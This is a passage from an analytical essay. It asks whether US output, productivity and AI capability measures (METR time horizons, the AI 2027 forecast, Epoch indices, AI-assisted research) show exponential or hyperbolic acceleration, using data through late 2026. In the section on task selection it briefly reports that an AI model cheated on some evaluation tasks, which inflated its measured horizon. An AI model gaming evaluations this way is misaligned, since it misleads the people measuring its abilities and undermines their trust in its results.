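The wage test relies on wages growing faster and faster even as machines replace workers. This happens in the model because labour stays useful and becomes very scarce relative to capital, though labour's share of income shrinks.

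The two dates are based on recent trends continuing at the same pace. They are a fair guide if capital displaces labour gradually, as in the model, but AI might raise the elasticity, which could not be predicted from estimates for earlier decades. One participant in the forum discussion objects that Nordhaus relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on an opinionated model of technological change. The tests are better evidence that fast growth had not begun by the mid-2010s, when the data end, than of when it might begin.

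### The same tests on data to 2026

Stanford's lab now updates a revised version of the tests every month. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's indicators: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It dropped the elasticity, which is hard to estimate promptly, and the ratio of capital to output, because it is unsure whether that ratio should rise or fall. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise, but if machines could build more machines, each unit of capital might eventually produce more output, and the ratio would fall.

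The July 2026 update grades 12 indicators.

| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of total factor productivity and of output per hour; two measures of capital's role along supply chains; energy consumption |
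| Contradictory | None |

To grade an indicator, the lab fits a trend with serially correlated errors to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It then simulates what would have happened if the trend had been flat since 2010. A recent value above 80% of the simulations is mild evidence, and one above 95% is strong. Chance alone should put two or three of the 12 indicators above the 80% threshold, but six are above it.

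That is less impressive than it sounds, because the simulations stop each trend in 2010, so a series that has kept rising at its old pace can count as strong evidence. The lab chose this rule to give credit for trends that persist, and it describes both of the strongest indicators as continuing their historical upward trend. These indicators are the modern equivalents of Nordhaus's two positive tests, and neither shows a break from trend. The three direct measures of growth are all neutral, and the lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

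### Output, productivity and income shares in 2026

Output data since July look stronger. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports the revised official estimate of growth from July to September. A month earlier, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis had estimated 3.4% in *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The 4.3% is an annual rate, so output rose by about 1.1% over the three months. In 2025, growth was at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first quarter, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth.

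Output per hour shows less sign of acceleration. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), Feng (2026) reports a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that output per hour has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and slightly faster recently. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that this growth had slowed in 2026.

The income data fit Nordhaus's model better, since capital's share was still rising in Stanford's July update. But the speed of the rise is more informative than its direction. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, describes an extreme scenario in which growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. In that scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% in about four years, or nearly four points a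 year, and almost one in five workers in cognitive jobs is unemployed. The trend Nordhaus found is much slower, with capital gaining about half a point a year.

All these figures are for the United States, while the hyperbolic forecast is for the world. Worldwide, productivity growth has slowed from 1.4% a year in the 2000s to about 0.8% in the 2020s, according to World Bank data in Leng Mou (2026), *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* ("The winners from AI growth may not be only China and the US").

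### An investment boom or faster productivity growth

Building a data centre and making its equipment add to GDP when the work is done, whether or not anyone later uses the centre. This spending raises GDP growth only while it is increasing. If data centre investment rose from 1% to 2% of GDP over two years, and domestic firms supplied everything, growth would be about half a percentage point higher in those two years. If investment then stayed at 2%, the extra growth would disappear. If productivity were growing faster, the extra growth would continue after the building stopped.

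The current investment boom is large. Business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4%, as Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection of $10.3 trillion in spending from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than in the railway, highway and telecommunications booms. Those booms are a useful precedent because US output per person kept growing by about 2% a year through all of them.

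*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates the boom's effect on GDP so far by using the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which data centre spending stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP, but this raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because roughly three-quarters of the spending goes on imports, which add nothing to US output. Including the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, raises the effect to about 0.6%. That is less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year over the two years or so since the boom began in mid-2024.

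Furman had published a very different estimate a year earlier. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his calculation that investment in data centres and information processing accounted for nearly all US growth in early 2025. Subtracting that investment from GDP without also subtracting the imports it pays for greatly overstates its effect. It also assumes that the workers and money would otherwise have gone unused. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) links the fall in housing investment to competition from data centres, and Furman finds that private investment outside computing and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP to 16.1%.

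Furman describes the signs of productivity gains from using AI as "debatable and not large", and deliberately leaves any such gains out of the simulation. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) agree, finding in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but mostly because of changes that came before generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

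Output per hour can also rise because each worker has more equipment, or because firms run existing equipment harder. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes both effects. That measure grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. One year of data is too noisy to prove that AI has had no effect, but it leaves little reason to treat the 2.5% growth as a technological boom.

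### How many quarters a break would take to show

The earlier example, in which a rise in average growth from 3% to 4% took nine years to detect, used a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points for annual growth. If growth is independent across quarters, this corresponds to a standard deviation of 3 points for quarterly growth at annual rates. A rise of d percentage points then takes (6/d)² quarters to reach two standard errors.

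| Rise in average growth | Quarters needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 144 |
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 3 points | 4 |
| 7 points | 1 |

On this assumption, a quarter at 4.3% is only 0.6 standard deviations above an average of 2.5%. Serial correlation and revisions would both lengthen the waits. The latest revision was 0.9 points.

A jump to 10% growth would stand out almost immediately, but one quarter would not be enough to show that explosive growth had begun. US output grew at an annual rate of about 35% in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses reopened after the first pandemic closures, but was still below its earlier peak. A fair test for explosive growth therefore has to measure growth from the previous peak and require it to last at least a year.

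### Forecasts by AI researchers and economists

Most forecasts of very fast growth come from people who work in AI. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk has endorsed this. Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean growth of 100% a year, though two doublings over the decade would need only about 15% a year.

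Moll and Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively, but they consider GDP growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline is 4–5%, because they think technology affects GDP only after long and variable lags.

Some predictions sound more extreme than they are. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions (EconoTimes, *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030*, 2026). Furman's figures imply that GDP is now about $34 trillion, so it would have to grow roughly 7% a year for four years to reach that level. If Clark's figure includes 2.5% annual inflation, real growth would be about 4.5% a year, which is Moll and Imas's baseline.

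Surveys of economists give much lower numbers. In the survey that Davidson relied on, published by Peter Christensen and colleagues in 2018, the mean forecast for growth in world output per person to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. The respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10 and were not asked about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely.

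In a newer survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues (2026) asked directly about AI. They questioned 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary dates the survey to between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical official and private medium-term forecasts. When asked to assume that AI would surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

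The difference between 3.5% and Amodei's 10–15% therefore can't come only from scepticism about AI. Disagreement about capabilities accounts for 5.2% of the variation in the survey's forecasts. The rest concerns how a given level of capability would affect the economy, which depends on the bottlenecks and speed of automation discussed earlier. Economists know more about those than AI researchers do, but economists' own models of full automation often produce much faster growth than the survey's forecasts. The forecasts may reflect judgement about delays, or reluctance to move far from the past century's average.

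| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Can be scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Growth of 30% or more is possible in the next decade | Mid-2030s |
| Karger and colleagues (median in each group) | 2025–26 | 2.5% a year | From 2030 |
| Amodei | 2026 | 10–15% a year is possible | No date given |
| Moll and Imas | 2026 | 4–5% baseline, above 10% extremely unlikely | 2036–2041 |
| Clark | 2026 | US GDP could reach $44 trillion | 2030 |

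None of these is due yet, and a forecast that something "could" happen is hard to prove wrong. A bet on whether US output per person will rise by at least 15% in one year by the end of 2033 is better defined. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which implies a probability of about 20%. The terms measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound like that of 2020 would not count. The same article reports that another economist, Gad Levanon, forecasts growth of 3–4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession.

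In February, Fortune (2026) reported the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that US productivity had risen by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. Brynjolfsson argued that the economy had reached a turning point and was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase". Part of his evidence was that output in the fourth quarter of 2025 seemed to be growing at 3.7% a year while firms hired few workers. The official figure for that quarter's growth is now 0.2% a year, which leaves output at the end of 2025 about 0.9% lower than the earlier figure implied. Output per hour still grew by about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to CSIS, but Mihov's account of a slowdown in 2026 does not fit a harvest phase. Brynjolfsson may still prove right, but the evidence for his claim has weakened.

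Furman expects a more modest increase, which will take longer to check. Feng reports that Furman expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year and rejects the idea of 10%. If quarterly productivity growth varies as much as output growth does, an increase of that size starting in 2025 would not be statistically clear until about 2034.

### Interest rates and share prices

Market prices could reveal expectations of fast growth before it happens. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates. In the standard formula, the real interest rate is a term for impatience plus the product of expected consumption growth and a number often set at 1 or more. With such a number, if everyone expected growth of 10% instead of 2%, long-term real rates should rise by at least eight percentage points.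 Firms borrowing to invest in more productive machines would also bid rates up.

Real interest rates have not risen that much. Stanford's lab finds that yields on ten-year inflation-indexed US government bonds are elevated but "not decisively outside of the historical distribution". This is strong evidence that investors as a whole don't expect explosive growth within ten years, but it doesn't rule out a small chance of it. If investors gave 10% growth a one-in-ten chance, the same formula implies that rates would rise by only about 0.8 percentage points.

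A rise of that size would be very hard to interpret. Furman explains that the AI boom is adding demand to an economy already at full employment, so the Federal Reserve has to keep interest rates higher to control inflation. Rates would rise even if AI never made anyone more productive. Heavy government borrowing could also raise rates. But people who expect machines to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which would hold rates down even if they also expected total output to grow quickly.

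Share prices look more like a forecast of transformation, but they can rise without faster economic growth. By Furman's count, seven companies linked to the AI buildout have more than tripled in value since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, while the rest of the US market has risen by about half. As Levanon points out in *Economic Outlook*, share prices reflect expected profits, market power and worldwide demand. A company's value can triple because it captures a larger part of an economy that is growing at its usual rate.

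Technology companies' spending is also a kind of forecast. The five largest invested $380 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest about twice that in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter calculate that a boom large enough to justify such plans would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. But if the sector made up 3% of GDP, multiplying its output by 2.7 would raise GDP only once, by about 5%. The companies may also be wrong. Macroeconomists surveyed in December 2026 considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next US recession, though most did not expect a recession soon (Econbrowser, *FT-Booth Survey*, 2026).

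### What GDP could miss

Official figures might miss a real acceleration. The Nobel laureate Michael Spence argues in Khanna (2026), *Now you see it, now you don't*, that the largest economic transformation in history may barely appear in them. GDP counts what people pay for, so a free chatbot that replaces a paid adviser can lower measured output while leaving its user better off. Statisticians also struggle to adjust prices for quality improvements, particularly in services such as medicine and education.

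Another problem is that when a firm adopts AI, its measured productivity falls at first and rises later, a pattern economists call a J-curve. The firm spends many hours on retraining and reorganisation. Those hours count as an input, but the knowledge they create mostly doesn't count as output. Feng reports that Furman thinks some firms are still on the downward part of the curve, most have hardly started, and perhaps 10% have already made substantial gains. The J-curve is a good reason to expect better productivity figures later, but people can use it to excuse any disappointing figure unless someone says in advance how long the delay should last.

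Free services alone could account for only a modest amount of unmeasured growth. If each of roughly 270 million American adults would pay $1,000 a year for AI services they now get free, the missing value would be $270 billion, or 0.8% of GDP. Spread over two years of adoption, that is 0.4 percentage points of growth a year. Nordhaus also looked for hidden gains outside the technology sector. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics recorded, industries that use them should have shown unexplained surges in productivity. He found no such surges in data up to 2014.

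Explosive growth would be far harder to miss. If true growth were 30% a year while the official figure was 3%, the economy would be twice its measured size after three years. Some of that extra production would need energy, which statisticians can measure without having to value improvements in products such as chatbots. Stanford's lab finds that growth in US energy consumption is close to its historical average and growth in electricity generation is slightly above it.

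## Applying the same checks to trends in AI capability

AI has had little visible effect on GDP so far, but direct measures of AI capability have grown far faster than any economy. Some forecasters have extrapolated these measures with hyperbolic curves, which put a singularity a few years away instead of a few decades. The checks used on world output apply here too, though the data cover only a few years.

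### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of software tasks and records how long each task takes. An AI model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

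In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by METR staff, extended the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now have a horizon of about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

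A constant doubling time makes this trend exponential. It would be hyperbolic if each doubling were shorter than the last by a fixed proportion. Suppose the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before. The doublings then take 5, 4.5, 4.05 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 50 months (5/0.1). The growth rate rises by a factor of 1/0.9 with each doubling, so the scale exponent, B, is about 0.15. This is well below Roodman's 0.55 for world output, but the singularity is much closer because the horizon doubles in months, while world output takes decades.

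An infinite time horizon is also less absurd than infinite output. It would mean only that a model's success rate never fell below half, however long the task. A system with finite abilities could achieve this, for example by reliably detecting and correcting its own mistakes. A singularity in the time horizon therefore would not by itself imply unlimited ability or a singularity in any other measure.

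### The timelines forecast behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent. The scenario rested partly on a separate forecast of when AI systems would be able to do the coding work of an AI company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply. One of the forecast's methods extended the trend in METR's time horizon. In the superexponential version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, put the chance of superexponential growth at 45%, not counting AI's help with AI research, which the forecast added separately.

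There were two main arguments for this shape. The first is that moving from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. The second is that if AI systems will eventually match people on tasks of any length, the horizon must become infinite at some date, which can't happen on an exponential curve. The second argument supports some curve with a singularity, but it isn't a reason to expect one this decade, and neither argument implies the 10% figure.

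In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal objected, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, that the assumed curve determined the date and the data had little influence on it. The 50-month example shows why. Starting from a horizon of an hour and a half, the curve reaches a working year (2,000 hours) after 33 months. If the true starting horizon were a thousand times shorter, about five seconds, the same curve would get there after 44 months. That is a delay of only 11 months, whereas the same error would delay an exponential forecast with 5-month doublings by 50 months.

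The date is much more sensitive to the rate of shortening. The singularity is 100 months away if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, and 33 months away if each is 15% shorter. Nobody had measured that rate. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response broadly sympathetic to publishing such forecasts, mentions that its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when experimenting with the code.

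Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that titotal had found some mistakes, promised to fix most of them, and paid a $500 bounty. They did not think the critique overturned their main conclusion. They also defended publishing the least bad model available, arguing that others could then see where the estimates came from and improve on them. This is a good reason to publish a model, but it doesn't make the model's date more reliable. Lifland had released an updated version shortly before the critique, though titotal thought most of the objections still applied to it.

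The group later replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Model, which represents research labour, computing power and automation more explicitly. Its first version put full automation of coding some years later than the original forecast, mainly because it projected less help from AI before that point. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher has published a simplified version of the model.

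### How the forecast compares with measurements since

The early results were well below the superexponential curve. In August 2025, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's time horizon at an 80% success rate was 25 minutes. Another commenter replied that the *AI 2027* curve required 4 hours by the end of the year. A third pointed out that the best score on a coding benchmark was 75%, compared with 85% by the end of August in the scenario.

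Progress in 2026 was faster. In January, when the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of passing 40 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and by November the figure was about a working week.

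The table starts from the 1.5-hour horizon of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and compares the 50-month hyperbolic curve with a constant doubling time of four months.

| Date | Each doubling 10% shorter, the first taking 5 months | Every doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| November 2026 | 35 hours | 41 hours |
| December 2027 | 1,300 hours | 390 hours |
| December 2028 | 1.7 million hours | 3,100 hours |
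| June 2029 | infinite | 8,800 hours |

Both columns are close to 40 hours, a working week, in November 2026. The second column was bound to match because four months is roughly the average doubling time since April 2025. Measurements to date therefore can't distinguish a curve with a singularity in 2029 from one that reaches tasks of about four working years at that date. By the end of 2027 the two should differ by a factor of three, which METR could detect if it had enough long tasks.

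Recent doubling times give some evidence against continued shortening. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, a pattern that looks hyperbolic. But after METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* put growth since 2024 at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The November update gives the same figure. If each doubling were 10% shorter than the last, three doublings in 2026 should have cut the doubling time to about 2.6 months.

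Performance on real work is much further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, Naam finds that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's data imply and 41 times as long as Google's data imply. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

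Those ratios probably exaggerate the gap, because some tasks in real work are impossible or badly specified. If no one could complete 15% of the tasks, a model has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which greatly shortens its measured horizon. The gap is smaller at 50%. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reports that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. So the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work is probably a few hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

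On another measure, progress is ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that AI is speeding up AI research several months earlier than *AI 2027* expected. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.)

### Whether progress changed pace in 2024

Several groups have looked for a structural break in AI progress. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record on the index. It then fitted two connected straight lines to their scores and estimated the date where the lines meet. The best fit put that date at 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

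The evidence for a break is moderate. The 90% range for the new slope runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one, and the range for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines score better than one on both standard measures that penalise extra parameters. But those scores imply a test statistic of about 9, which is close to the threshold of 8.7 given earlier for a break at an unknown date. That threshold is only a rough guide for 17 observations, each a record that had to exceed the one before. Epoch AI also did not compare the break with a smooth acceleration, which can be mistaken for a break.

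Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, including a hyperbola, to four measures of AI progress, then tested each curve on models released in the six months after the data used to fit it. Three measures showed acceleration: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described these three best overall. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study could not determine a precise growth rate.

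The fourth measure, from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not trained their models for these conditions, which may explain the difference, but the benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Together, the results favour a change of pace followed by steady progress, rather than a hyperbola. METR had similarly found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizon of earlier models, released from 2019 to March 2025, much better than a hyperbolic one.

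### Explanations for the break

New training methods are the leading explanation for the acceleration. Around 2024, AI companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever succeeded. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, the areas where Epoch AI found acceleration.

*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that the faster trend seems to begin in early 2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September. Epoch AI's first method may explain part of this gap. It required the two trend lines to meet, so a sudden jump in September would appear as a steeper slope that began some months earlier. The later study allowed for a jump and found one. But several models on the faster trend were not reasoning models, so the new reasoning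 methods may not be the only cause of the speedup.

The acceleration may also depend on which tasks METR used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when the tasks changed, the estimated doubling time for recent years became much shorter, while the doubling time since 2019 barely moved, from 195.8 to 196.5 days. Long tasks are a particular problem, since only 5 of the 228 tasks in that version took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and its horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

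Errors in the human times seem less important for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that allowing for these errors changes the doubling time by less than 10%, though a systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR may have hired more skilled people for harder tasks, but this is untested. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the bias would grow with difficulty.

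A claim that AI progress is accelerating needs a scale on which one extra unit always means the same improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no such scale. The time horizon has natural units, but equal proportional increases in it are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that for AI models, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

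This could explain some of the apparent speed-up in 2024. o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes in September and o1 had one of 39 minutes in December, so the best models were just leaving the easy stretch. It can't explain the continued fast growth since then, when each tenfold increase should have been harder. World output doesn't have this problem, because a doubling of GWP means roughly the same thing at any level, even if statisticians struggle to measure it.

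### Mathematics, revenue and chips

The sharpest break is in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of results by AI. That is more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record was four in a year. AI Impacts' older *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives a similar baseline. It found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, which implies that about one in 300 would be resolved every six months.

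The change is clear without a statistical test, but we can learn little from the series about the shape of AI progress. Each problem counts as either open or resolved, so a steady improvement in ability can produce a sudden burst once ability passes the level that many problems require. The cost of trying has also fallen sharply. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a total of roughly $2,000 for finding the solutions to an earlier set of ten open problems that OpenAI solved. The series also has to slow down soon, because at the recent pace the other 68 problems would last about 13 months.

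AI companies' revenue seems to be accelerating too. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it grew.

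Two constant growth rates can produce this pattern. If one company grows 3.5-fold a year, another grows tenfold, and the faster one starts with a tenth of the total, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. A hyperbola would fit those three years well, but the total can never grow more than tenfold a year. Epoch AI's separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models have the same effect. The record speeds up when the faster line takes over, then rises steadily.

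Growth in computing power does not look hyperbolic in either of two series from Epoch AI. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that growth in the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The capacity of all chips sold to date to run AI agents, estimated in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), is growing faster, largely because newer chips suit the work better, but Epoch AI expects that growth to slow as well.

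### Whether AI research feeds on itself

A hyperbolic model of AI progress needs a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, which produces still better AI. The strongest evidence for such a loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

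The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis. It falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the attribution to AI, which matters most.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithmic progress has to be two to three times as fast to double the total. Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because the easiest discoveries are made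 first, the increase may now need to be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold, though people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

The same calculation shows why a doubling in the pace of progress doesn't establish that progress is hyperbolic. Under diminishing returns, a one-off increase in research labour produces a burst of progress that gradually fades. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to add enough research to produce the next improvement in less time.

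Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. Better AI adds research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better AI. Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he previously believed. His view of the second has changed less, since a doubling of pace rules out only severe shortages of computing power for experiments, and milder ones could still take effect later. For the third, he sees some evidence that progress has been easier to produce than expected, partly because of reinforcement learning. He concludes that full automation of AI research will probably come sooner than he thought, but he only moderately raises his estimate of the chance that it would lead to ever faster progress.

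Chips matter in that second stage because they accumulate slowly. Better AI raises revenue, which pays for more chips, but factories take years to build. If experiments need computing power, and its supply grows 2.5-fold a year whatever AI does, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would eventually have to wait for chips.

Results from inside OpenAI show uneven progress towards automation. The success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The tasks that still need people limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI did four-fifths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would be only five times as fast.

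AI systems have been weakest at inventing new methods. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the tests useful.

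These failures are surprising because models have produced new ideas in mathematics. Feedback probably explains the difference. A computer can check a proof quickly, whereas a training method needs expensive experiments, and the value of a new test is a matter of judgement. The loop therefore seems to work for well-defined tasks, which may be enough to double the pace of progress. Whether it can keep accelerating progress depends on how much of AI research consists of such tasks, and on how well models newer than those Epoch AI tested perform.

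### How past forecasts have done

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd scored forecasts covering 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, and the public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

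This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that expect AI progress to return to its older, slower pace. It is weaker evidence that progress is hyperbolic. The forecasts cover the same 18 months and many missed for the same reason, so they amount to far fewer independent misses. An exponential trend that became steeper in 2024 would also have outpaced forecasts based on the earlier trend. The errors also went in both directions, since the leaders of AI companies, who expected the fastest progress, were slightly too optimistic.
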